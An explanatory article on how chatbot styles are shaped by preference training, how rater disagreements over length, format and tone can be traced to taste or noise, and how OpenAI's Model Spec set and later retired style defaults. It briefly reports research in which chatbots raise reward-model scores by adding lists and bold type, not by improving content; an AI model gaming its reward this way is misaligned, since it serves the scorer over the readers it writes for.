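# House Style Rules for AI Assistants and Disputes of Taste

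## How a chatbot acquires a style

The company that develops an AI chatbot chooses much of how it writes, including how much formatting it uses, how long its answers run, when it may use emoji and how warm it sounds. An organisation that fixes such choices for everything it issues in its own name has a house style. In a chatbot, these choices are mostly defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else.

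Suppose a user asks how to sleep better. One answer is a single sentence advising a regular bedtime, no coffee after mid-afternoon, and a bedroom as dark and quiet as possible. Another opens with a title and a crescent-moon emoji, then gives the same advice as bullet points under two headings, "Tonight" and "Every day". Two raters compare the answers. Raters are people whom a developer pays or asks to judge chatbot answers, usually by choosing the better of two. Both are careful, agree that the advice is sound, and picture the same reader. One picks the sentence because it sounds like a person talking, while the other picks the list because it is easy to scan.

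*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method that gives chatbots much of their manner, uses a similar pair of answers about sleep, but its formatted answer also contains more advice. Real pairs usually differ in both form and content. The book's other example is about tone, with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, while the other first acknowledges that the situation is stressful and then suggests one quick run-through. Here too, preferring either reply need not be a mistake.

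### From comparisons to habits

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, and at that stage it does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of both his terms, then stopped.

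The further training follows a recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. They then collect preference comparisons, in each of which a rater judges which of two answers to the same request is better. They use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers to requests. In the last step, the chatbot generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The steps that use comparisons are called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

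A comparison carries very little information. In an early Anthropic project, raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the reward model received only an "A" or "B". The record shows which answer the rater preferred but not why. If a rater chose the formatted sleep answer for its headings, the choice also counts in favor of its emoji.

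The effect on style can be large. Lambert prints two versions of a smaller Tülu 3 model answering the same question, what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. Before training on comparisons, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. Afterwards it wrote a longer answer with similar information, broken into five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. (The developers of that model used a shortcut that learns from the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.)

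### One score for every rater

To turn choices into scores, developers most often use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, written r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first response leads by one point, and to 88% if it leads by two. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

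The formula has no term for the rater. It gives each answer a single score for everybody and treats disagreement between raters as random variation around that score. Suppose 100 raters compare the two sleep answers and 60 choose the prose. The best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.405 in favour of prose. The gap would be the same if every rater were close to indifferent and picked the prose six times in ten, or if 60 raters always wanted prose and 40 always wanted lists. In the second case, the formula treats the steady taste of 40 people as noise.

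More data of the same sort does not solve the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists differences among raters as one way real preferences violate the formula's assumption. It cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the types of rater who made them; raters would have to rank three or more answers. Researchers have proposed richer models. *MiCRo* (2025), for instance, replaces the single score with a mixture of Bradley-Terry formulas, one for each group of like-minded raters. The standard version still gives each answer one score, which the chatbot is trained to increase.

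Training can then exaggerate any bias in the scores. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with pairs of answers that were identical except that one used a list. A reward model whose training data contained no lists chose the list version 51% of the time, close to chance. When comparisons in which the list always won made up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of comparisons favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

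Zhang and colleagues next trained chatbots against reward models of this kind. The chatbots began to use more bold type and lists, and the increase was largest under methods that keep generating and scoring fresh answers. The researchers' explanation is that a model can raise its score more easily by changing the format than by improving the content. They worked with small models from 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems.

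A slim majority of raters might largely determine a chatbot's style. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting from its starting point during this training, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting odds of answer A against answer B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 0.1, a value that Zhang and colleagues used in some of their runs, the 60-to-40 vote for prose multiplies the odds by about 58. A chatbot that began by writing prose and lists equally often would then write prose 98% of the time, even though 40% of the raters wanted lists. Real training does not reach this ideal.

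Lambert explains the length of chatbot answers in much the same way. Average users often like longer, more complete answers, and developers train their models towards the average preferences of many raters, so the models become wordy even for people who prefer shorter answers.

### Three places to write a rule down

A chatbot can acquire a style without anyone choosing it. A developer who wants to choose the style can put a rule in the annotation guidelines, a model specification or a system prompt. These documents have different readers and take effect at different times.

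Annotation guidelines are the written instructions for raters on how to judge. Raters read them before they compare anything, so a rule placed here changes their choices, which change the reward model and then, after the next round of training, the chatbot. Lambert describes these guidelines as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which a developer agrees with the firm that supplies the raters. Under a typical contract, the comparisons then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. An instruction to favour prose for short everyday questions should change the second rater's vote in the sleep example, though perhaps not reliably. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

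A model specification is a developer's document describing how its models are meant to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish them. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document is mainly for human readers: the company's staff, users, outside developers, researchers and policymakers. Staff train models towards the text and test models against it, usually aiming up to three months ahead. A style rule therefore has no effect until somebody builds it into training data or a test, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully match the document. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI dropped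 most of its style rules in October 2026.

The companies probably don't distinguish sharply between guidelines and specification internally. In *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, an essay on Interconnects, Lambert guessed that OpenAI's training team already had a similar document before the public one and used it when collecting comparisons. His guess is plausible, but he made it from outside the company. Anthropic uses its counterpart to the Model Spec, which it calls a constitution, to guide Claude's training.

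The system prompt is text, usually unseen by the user, that the developer places before a conversation to instruct the model. The model processes it afresh in every conversation, so a new rule takes effect in the next conversation without retraining and lapses when the developer deletes it. This makes the system prompt the quickest place to correct a habit, but it still depends on training, which is slower. "No yapping" was once a popular instruction for curbing wordy answers, and the Interconnects essay points out that developers have to collect and balance large sets of both brief and expansive examples for one model to be brief on request and expansive otherwise.

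### House style in publishing

Publishers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. Reporters on the same newspaper may disagree about whether to write "organise" or "organize", or whether to put a comma before the "and" that closes a list. Both sides have reasons, and readers understand either form. To avoid having the same argument every evening, the newspaper picks one form, records it in a style guide and uses it everywhere. Oxford University Press chose "-ize" and the extra comma, while the Associated Press, an American news agency, leaves the comma out of simple lists.

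A house style rule ends an argument without showing that anyone was wrong. A reporter who favors a comma the rule forbids can still favor it, but leaves it out at work. The newspaper gains consistency, and its staff no longer spend hours on the question. That is enough to justify rules about spelling and commas, because almost any answer would do as long as everyone gives the same one.

Style guides also tell writers to put the main point first, choose short words and break up long texts with headings. Publishers defend this advice differently, by claiming that it helps readers. That claim can be false, and following the advice consistently would not make it true. A newspaper that buried the main point of every article, for example, would be consistent but still bad to read.

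Some chatbot style rules only need to be consistent, such as whether headings take capital letters or bullet points end with a full stop. Rules on length, lists and warmth are harder to treat that way, because a developer who sets them usually means to make answers better for readers. Lambert holds that the style of a piece of information is crucial to how people learn it. If so, a poor choice here hinders readers more than a stray comma would. Emoji fall in between, since some readers find that they help in scanning a page, while for others they are purely a matter of taste.

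A newspaper prints one text for all its readers, so it has to choose a single form. A chatbot writes each answer for one person and could give one user a list and the next a paragraph. There is therefore less reason for a chatbot's style to be uniform than a newspaper's, but a single choice has a much wider reach because the same default may affect many millions of people.

If the developer in the sleep example writes a rule, "use prose for short answers", the two raters will probably agree the next time they see such a pair, though the second rater will still like lists better. It is an open question whether the rule settles their dispute fairly or replaces the tastes of many people with those of the one team that wrote it.

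## Which disagreements over style are matters of taste

A disagreement between two raters is a matter of taste if it remains once both understand the task, the facts and the reader's needs in the same way. In the sleep example, we assumed they did. In real data, a developer sees only that one rater chose the prose and another chose the list, and four other causes can produce the same record.

One rater may have clicked on the list without reading either answer. The instruction may have been unclear, so that one rater took "more helpful" to mean more informative and the other took it to mean easier to act on. The raters may have pictured readers with different needs, such as someone awake at three in the morning and someone planning a new routine. Or a rater with no preference may have picked an answer because the form required one. A rule favouring prose would probably make raters agree more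 often in all these cases, even where their disagreement had nothing to do with taste.

### What raters split over

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements between raters by cause. It uses the individual verdicts behind two public datasets, which were previously available only in combined form. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score. They counted a pair as split if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this count, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split.

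The researchers then read 100 random split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
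| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer listed factors to consider in 356 words and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a typical disagreement over format, one account of regional hot pot in China used a numbered list and the other used headings.

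To check the list of causes, three of the researchers labelled 50 new split pairs from each dataset. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when they had to match on the full set of causes. They agreed moderately about why raters differed, so the percentages are approximate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most splits come from individual preferences, not mistakes. The shares do make it hard to blame every split on mistakes, but many of the style splits may not be about taste either. In one of their examples, a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation. How technical the answer should be depends on what the user already knows, which the raters had to guess. The same is true of many splits over length. Each rater also judged each pair only once, so the data cannot show whether someone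 who preferred the short necklace answer would prefer it again a week later.

Whatever their cause, these splits disappear in training. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs not used in training. Ideally, a reward model would give two answers nearly equal scores when raters are sharply divided, so a small gap would indicate a split. The researchers measured how well the gap identified strongly split pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 for MultiPref and 0.48 for HelpSteer2. Training on every individual verdict instead did not help. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did better, at 0.62 and 0.58, and was just as accurate at predicting raters' choices. With the standard models, a disputed preference for lists can therefore influence a chatbot as strongly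 as a preference that every rater shares.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

The most direct way to find out whether someone has a preference is to ask them twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

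Two people with identical tastes could disagree on nearly a third of comparisons because each is inconsistent. Suppose a rater picks a favourite answer with probability p each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8. Two such raters who favour the same answer will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The study was small, and its answers differed in content as well as style, so the figure for pure style disputes could be higher or lower.

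Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed using agreement between raters together with each rater's consistency over time. If raters disagree with each other but each is consistent, the question is probably subjective. If they are also inconsistent over time, the item is more likely to be ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling to be poor. In a test, 16 people labelled text that had divided earlier raters, in four tasks such as deciding whether a message was offensive. They labelled the same text again two weeks later. People agreed with each other 67% of the time and with their own earlier labels only 74% of the time.

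The proposal did not hold up well when two researchers marked the disputed items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks bore no clear relation to how consistent raters had been with their own earlier answers, and on some tasks the two researchers hardly agreed with each other. A repeat test is therefore better at ruling out taste than at proving it. Raters are not always inconsistent, though. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which presents a statistical framework for human labels, lasting differences between raters explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did.

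### When there is no preference to find

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether a rating expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with other ratings. The paper draws on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers, apparently because they had no opinion and were being cooperative.

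The paper divides ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference, and it shows up as a large change when the same person rates the same item again. A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot from whatever stands out, so it tends to shift when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when a rater has not read the answer. Swapping the order of the answers can expose it, as can an impossible rating, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the question. A genuine preference stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, fits the same person's ratings of similar items, and predicts what that person would choose in practice.

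The position paper includes a new analysis of PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, possibly seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

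To study the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, 17% of ratings still differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The researchers also ran their own survey, with only 15 participants and two pairs of reworded requests. About 13% of the participants changed their score by 15 points or more.

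None of this measures how often people lack style preferences. The researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores clashed, so the shares do not describe ratings in general. They also decided what counted as a non-attitude partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, and they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that group. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation, and for house style it is a doubtful one. People may well care whether a greeting comes with an emoji, even if it is hard to imagine strong feelings about a single ordinary greeting. Someone could also rate greetings erratically on a 100-point scale and still pick the same one of two every time.

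Consistency checks also miss unclear instructions. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass every check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criterion, or using statistical methods to compare how different groups apply it.

A rater's fluent reason for liking bullet points does not prove a lasting taste for them, so asking raters to justify their choices is less useful than it sounds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the next page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of these trials they did not object. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of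 the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Some explanations still fit the original choice, so participants had not always lost track of it.

### How raters read before they disagree

Recording how raters read can give some idea of whether they disagree because of carelessness or hesitation. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called PreferRead by blurring the text of 1,000 comparisons and having raters uncover it with the mouse as they read. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

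Raters who disagreed had read almost the same share of the words as raters who agreed (57% against 58%), so skimming does not seem to explain the disagreements. Raters also did not lean towards the first or the second answer. Those who disagreed reread less often but switched between the two answers more often, and they read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315.

The researchers interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. If they are right, some disagreements come from raters who were nearly indifferent and happened to choose differently. But the differences are small, and slow reading could also reflect a real conflict between two things a rater values, such as thoroughness and brevity. Raters also had to uncover the text with a mouse, which is an unusual way to read.

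In disputes about length, it matters that raters tended to skip the ends of answers. They skipped an average of about 22 words in the answer they rejected, compared with 16 in the one they preferred. A rater who stops reading a long answer partway through may be reacting to its length without knowing what the rest contains.

### Testing four disputes

A developer can narrow down the cause of a disagreement by repeating the question, swapping the order of the answers and stating the reader's purpose. The first two can be done together. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again much later with the answers in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point, though similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference. In a preference comparison, a rater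 who picks the left-hand answer both times has chosen by position rather than by the text.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested whether raters agree more when they know more about the reader. They added short follow-up questions with answers, such as whether someone asking about coffee has high blood pressure. Agreement among human raters rose from 66–71% to 71–75%, on a measure that counts a two-to-one vote as 66%. When the chatbots also used this information to write their answers, agreement rose by almost nine points for one pair of models, the only statistically significant increase among human raters. Raters also cited style, tone or length less often to justify their choices. Some of the apparent disagreement over style was therefore about readers' needs, but much disagreement remained.

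Some of the added details said how long or how technical the answer should be. Those details are useful for evaluating a chatbot, but in a test for taste they would decide the dispute in advance. The statement should describe what the reader is trying to do without specifying the form of the answer.

Suppose a user with high blood pressure asks whether coffee is safe, and raters split between a 50-word answer and a 350-word answer. The developer should first make sure that both answers contain the same warnings, because otherwise the raters may be disagreeing about medicine. The most informative test is then to tell raters the user's purpose, such as deciding whether to have a second cup or preparing questions for a doctor. If most raters choose the short answer for the first purpose and the long one for the second, the original split was about what the user needed. Taste accounts only for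 the disagreement that persists within each situation and reappears when the same raters see the two answers again in reverse order. That would probably be a small part of the original disagreement.

Suppose a user types "Hello" and gets two replies that are identical except that one ends with a waving-hand emoji. Raters who prefer different replies cannot be disagreeing about facts and are unlikely to have different purposes in mind, although stating a setting, such as a bank's help desk, would remove some doubt. The main alternative to taste is that the raters do not care. To test this, they should be allowed to answer "no preference" and should judge several such pairs over a few days, with the order varied. A rater choosing at random would have only a 1 in 64 chance of picking the plain version in all of six comparisons. If some raters reliably choose the plain greeting and others reliably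 choose the emoji, the remaining explanation is taste.

**A table for three items.** Suppose a user asks for a comparison of three phone contracts, and raters disagree about whether the answer should use a table. If the contracts differ only in price, one sentence can cover them. If they also differ in length, data allowance and roaming charges, the reader has twelve facts to keep apart, and a table may help. The developer should tell raters whether the user wants the cheapest contract or is weighing several features, and whether the user is reading on a narrow screen. The developer can also time readers as they look for a particular fact and count their mistakes. If readers do equally well with both versions, and raters make the same choices with the versions in the opposite order and with other sets of three items, the raters' disagreement is one of taste. If readers are faster with the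 table, that is evidence that it is useful, even if some raters still dislike tables.

**A dry or an enthusiastic explanation.** Two answers explain why leaves change colour with the same facts at the same length, but one sounds like an encyclopedia and the other like a keen teacher. Unclear instructions are a serious risk because "better" could mean clearer or more enjoyable, so raters need to know which to judge and whether the reader is a curious adult or a bored twelve-year-old. Repeating the comparison in reverse order, with a few different topics and slightly different wordings of the question, would then show whether raters consistently prefer one tone. The enthusiastic version should not praise the user, because raters might dislike the flattery rather than the enthusiasm.

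### Which splits call for a rule

A style rule is a reasonable way to settle a disagreement if raters still make opposite choices after these tests. Of the four cases, the emoji and the tone of an explanation are most likely to qualify, along with any disagreement that remains in the other two once raters have the same reader in mind. More data would describe these disagreements more precisely but wouldn't resolve them, so someone has to choose a default. How many users share the losing raters' taste is a separate question.

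When raters have no preference, a rule can still make answers consistent without making them worse for those raters. But the developer should not present their votes as support for the rule, because a narrow majority for emoji is not a reason to use them if the raters chose at random.

The other causes need different repairs:

- Careless ratings call for attention checks, and for discarding the worst of the data.
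- If raters understood a criterion differently, the developer should define it. The annotation guidelines are the natural place, and the new definition may look much like a style rule, but it tells raters what they are judging without choosing a side in a dispute of taste.
- Where readers' needs differ, a rule has to name the circumstances, for example by reserving tables for comparisons across several features. Alternatively, the chatbot can ask what the user is trying to do. A flat rule to keep medical answers short would end the disagreement by ignoring one of the two readers.
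- Near-indifference calls for letting raters declare a tie, and for giving slight preferences less weight in training.

Testing every comparison this way would be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items, which would suit style rules well because a developer has a limited number to decide. For example, before banning emoji from greetings, a developer could show the same raters a few dozen pairs of greetings twice.

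## OpenAI's Model Spec: style rules as defaults, and their retirement in 2026

Until October 2026, OpenAI settled many disputes of this kind in its Model Spec. The document had rules on how formal ChatGPT should sound, how much formatting it should use and how much wonder it should show at a scientific idea. Nearly all of them were defaults, so their effect on a user depended on how easily each one could be overridden.

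### What it takes to change a default

In the 27 October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) assigned one of five levels of authority to every instruction, including messages in a conversation and the Spec's own rules. An instruction at a higher level overrides a conflicting one at a lower level. In the Spec, a "developer" is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, such as a shop with its own chatbot.

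| Level | Who issues instructions at this level | What can override one of the Spec's rules at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | A system message from OpenAI |
| Developer | Application developers; the Spec adds some defaults | An explicit instruction from the developer |
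| User | Users; the Spec adds some defaults | An explicit request from a user or developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI, through the Spec | An explicit request, or context that implies one |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, for example on helping to build weapons. Style rules sat at the two lowest levels, so a user's request for one-sentence answers overrode every style default. Only a conflicting instruction from OpenAI or the application's developer could override that request.

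The difference between the two lowest levels matters most for style. A user-level default yields only to an explicit request for something else, while a guideline also yields to hints. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request doesn't mention swearing but implies it, so the guideline against swearing gives way.

OpenAI wrote that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at guideline level, to give users control and avoid being paternalistic. It also promised that personalisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above that level. On a plain reading, ChatGPT could infer from a user's habits that they wanted shorter paragraphs, but only a request could switch off a user-level default.

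### One greeting, two verdicts

Most of the Spec's rules come with short examples, in which OpenAI labels some replies compliant and others violations. Two examples for the rule "Be suitably professional" show how a guideline can be set aside. Under this rule, the model should by default sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and should write answers that a user could show to a teacher or a doctor.

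In one example, a user types "Hello." The compliant reply is "Hello! How can I assist you today?" The violation is "Yo! What's up?" followed by a grinning emoji, which OpenAI faults as unprofessional. In the other example, the user types "yooooooooo" and the verdicts on the same two replies are reversed, because the polite one is too formal for someone who writes like that.

The second user has not asked for anything, but the spelling of one word is enough to change the default. A rater who saw only the two replies, without the user's message, could not apply the rule. The user also has to signal a preference for a casual tone, so someone who would enjoy a casual chatbot but happens to type "Hello." gets a reply that sounds like a colleague's.

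Both cases are easy, because few people who type "yooooooooo" want a formal answer. "Hey" or "hi there" would be harder, and OpenAI gave no such example. The pair also leaves unclear whether a polite greeting may end with a waving-hand emoji, since the faulted reply has both slang and an emoji. The style section had no separate rule on emoji, but elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI approved an emoji in a draft tweet for a bakery.

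The right format also depends on context in a coding example. An application developer asks for a web form and specifies "no markdown formatting". The compliant reply contains only the code, while the violation adds "Sure!" and wraps the code in a formatted block. OpenAI notes that the verdicts would be reversed if the developer had left out those words, because the model would then assume that a person was reading the reply rather than that a program would use it.

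### Formatting and length

The October 2025 text covered formatting only briefly. Under the guideline "Be clear and direct", the model should use bold type, italics and bullet points "judiciously" to help the reader scan a response. It should also avoid purple prose, hyperbole and clichés, and answer questions directly instead of listing facts. In the spec's example, a model asked for the capital of France should name Paris rather than begin with the country's history, art and architecture.

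Another guideline made Markdown the normal format. Markdown marks headings, bold type, lists and tables with ordinary characters, which the application displays as formatting. The guideline also added LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, so that an equation could have its own line. It did not cover when a list is better than a sentence.

The word "judiciously" does not settle that either. A rater who liked the bulleted advice on sleep could say the bullets make it easier to scan. The other rater could reply that three tips need no title, headings or moon, and both would be applying the same rule. A newspaper's style guide has a fixed rule for the comma in a list, but for the most common formatting dispute OpenAI named a purpose and left the decision to judgement.

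OpenAI's rule on length, "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", listed competing considerations. The reasons for longer answers were that the model should be detailed and educational, take on laborious tasks without complaint, and produce something immediately usable, such as a complete email. The reasons for shorter ones were that the model can produce only a limited amount of text in each message and should not stop halfway, and that redundant text wastes users' time and costs application developers money, since they generally pay by the token (a word or piece of a word).

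OpenAI did not assign weights to these considerations. The case for brevity is mainly about cost and cut-off answers, and leaves out how much the reader already knows and whether they dislike long answers.

The examples for this rule are mostly about willingness to do tedious work. In one, a user wants a list of every week between late November 2023 and early May 2024, and the faulted reply offers only to count them. The compliant list gets the date of its last Monday wrong, but this seems irrelevant to the example's point. In another, a user wants variables renamed throughout a file too long for one message. The model should say that the file is too long, do the first part and offer to continue. Refusing, abridging the file and running out of space partway through are all violations.

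Another rule, "Have conversational sense", came closer to what raters argue about. It called for long answers when the topic was complicated or sensitive or the user wanted step-by-step advice, and short answers to casual chat and simple factual questions. The question about a gold or silver necklace, which split raters over length, fits neither description well because it is simple but asks for advice and has no factual answer.

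A narrower instruction helps more there. OpenAI wanted the model to avoid repeated apologies, reminders that it is an AI, and empty hedges, such as a remark that no single solution suits everyone. The short necklace answer included the remark that the choice depends on the person, which is close to an empty hedge. A rater following the rule might mark the answer down for offering little, whatever its length.

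### Traits that context could not change

Both levels contained rules on tone. This table leaves out the rules for voice conversations and a few narrower ones, such as those on refusals.

| User level: changed only by an explicit request | Guideline level: changed by context too |
|---|---|
| Love humanity | Be clear and direct |
| Be rationally optimistic | Be suitably professional |
| Be responsible | Be warm |
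| Be interesting and interested | Avoid being condescending or patronizing |
| Be curious | Use Markdown with LaTeX extensions |
| Have conversational sense | Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits |

If a user asked only short, businesslike questions, the model could respond with less warmth and fewer headings under these rules, but it was supposed to stay curious and optimistic until someone told it to stop. Formatting was therefore easier to change than curiosity or optimism, even though it affects whether people can find what they need.

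"Be rationally optimistic" described a model that is hopeful without sugar-coating anything and draws inspiration from humanity's history of innovation. In the example, a user has been drawing for some time but is still bad at faces. The compliant reply agrees that faces are hard and suggests practising one feature at a time. The violating reply says, in effect, that the drawings are probably better than the user thinks. Most raters would agree that this reply fails because it gives the user nothing to do, so the example was mainly about usefulness even though the rule concerned tone.

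*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's March 2026 post explaining the document, gives a reason for having two levels. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults because people need to rely on them. They should not drift with what the post calls "vibes", and requiring an explicit request to change them keeps any departure visible.

The reason is a good one for objectivity, because a model that slowly took on a user's politics could mislead that user without either of them mentioning it. It is much weaker for curiosity, since anyone can see when answers have become drier, and nobody is deceived. The same post gives tone and style as examples of guideline-level defaults. In the October 2025 text, that was true of warmth and professionalism but not of curiosity or optimism. OpenAI may have been simplifying, or it may have thought of curiosity and optimism as character.

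The practical difference was probably smaller than it looks in the table. The user-level rule "Have conversational sense" only required a model to respond in whatever way suited the situation, so the model could follow it exactly and still adapt.

### A good answer marked as a violation

The clearest judgment of taste in the October 2025 text appears in an example about encryption, under "Be curious". The user has heard from a friend about end-to-end encryption, which makes messages unreadable to everyone except the sender and the recipient, and wants the gist without hard mathematics. After a first explanation, the user asks how two apps can agree on a secret key.

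OpenAI published three answers, all of which name the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In this exchange, each app picks a private number and combines it with public values, using a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Both apps arrive at the same secret without sending it.

The compliant answer begins "That's the clever part!" and calls it elegant that security can come from the properties of numbers. It ends by asking whether the user has looked at network traffic with a program like Wireshark. Another answer covers nearly the same steps in three plain sentences, then offers to outline them. OpenAI marked this one as a violation, noting that it was a good answer in a dry tone. OpenAI also marked a third answer, in which the numbers whirl in an "intricate mathematical dance", as a violation for being romanticised and performative.

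The verdict on the dry answer has some merit. The answer uses terms such as "public parameters" and "insecure channel", which might put off a beginner, and it is vaguer about why an eavesdropper cannot work backwards. But OpenAI did not give those reasons. It concedes in its note that the answer is good and objects only to the tone. The question about Wireshark also seems further from what this user wanted than an offer to go through the steps.

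A developer could test how much of the dispute is taste by giving both answers the same vocabulary and closing offer, then asking raters twice, as with the two explanations of why leaves change colour. Some raters would very likely still choose the dry version, and they would not be mistaken, even though the Spec favours the other. OpenAI had decided how much enthusiasm its model should show and wrote that decision in the same form as a rule about accuracy.

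The example also shows how much curiosity is wanted, which the words "be curious" leave open, by including one answer that is too cool and one that is too excited. OpenAI used the same arrangement several times. When a user wonders at the orbits of the planets, one faulted answer is accurate but detached and the other goes too far. When a new birdwatcher describes small yellow birds, the compliant answer and the overeager one both suggest warblers or goldfinches and ask where the birds were.

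The distinctions become very fine under "Be warm". In its example, a user dreads Monday, and the compliant reply suggests a good coffee or a playlist for the commute. One violation suggests an epic breakfast and the user's favourite songs, which OpenAI calls hyperbolic. Another suggests a decadent latte or a silly podcast, which OpenAI says lacks subtlety. All three replies give practically the same advice, and thoughtful people could rank them in any order.

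OpenAI's Model Spec classed warmth as a guideline, so the assistant could be less warm in response to a user's manner alone. Users who preferred dry explanations had to ask for them, because curiosity was not a guideline.

### Why OpenAI wrote defaults down

The Model Spec gives OpenAI's main reason for writing defaults, using the example of a request for code. The user might want a detailed explanation or just code that runs. In theory a model could work out which from general principles, but OpenAI considered it impractical to do this every time and thought it would make the model's behaviour less predictable. A written default gives everyone the same starting point, and application developers can remove it if it does not suit their product.

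The March 2026 post added that people who know the defaults don't have to write full instructions for every conversation and can still steer tone, depth and format. A public text lets users tell whether something they dislike is a mistake or intentional, and gives OpenAI's staff a common vocabulary.

OpenAI also spelled out the right behaviour because earlier models could not reliably derive it from broad principles. For example, "Be clear and direct" once advised models to work through a hard calculation before stating the answer, which newer models learn to do in training. Another reason was that any model, however capable, sees only the conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the answer is for.

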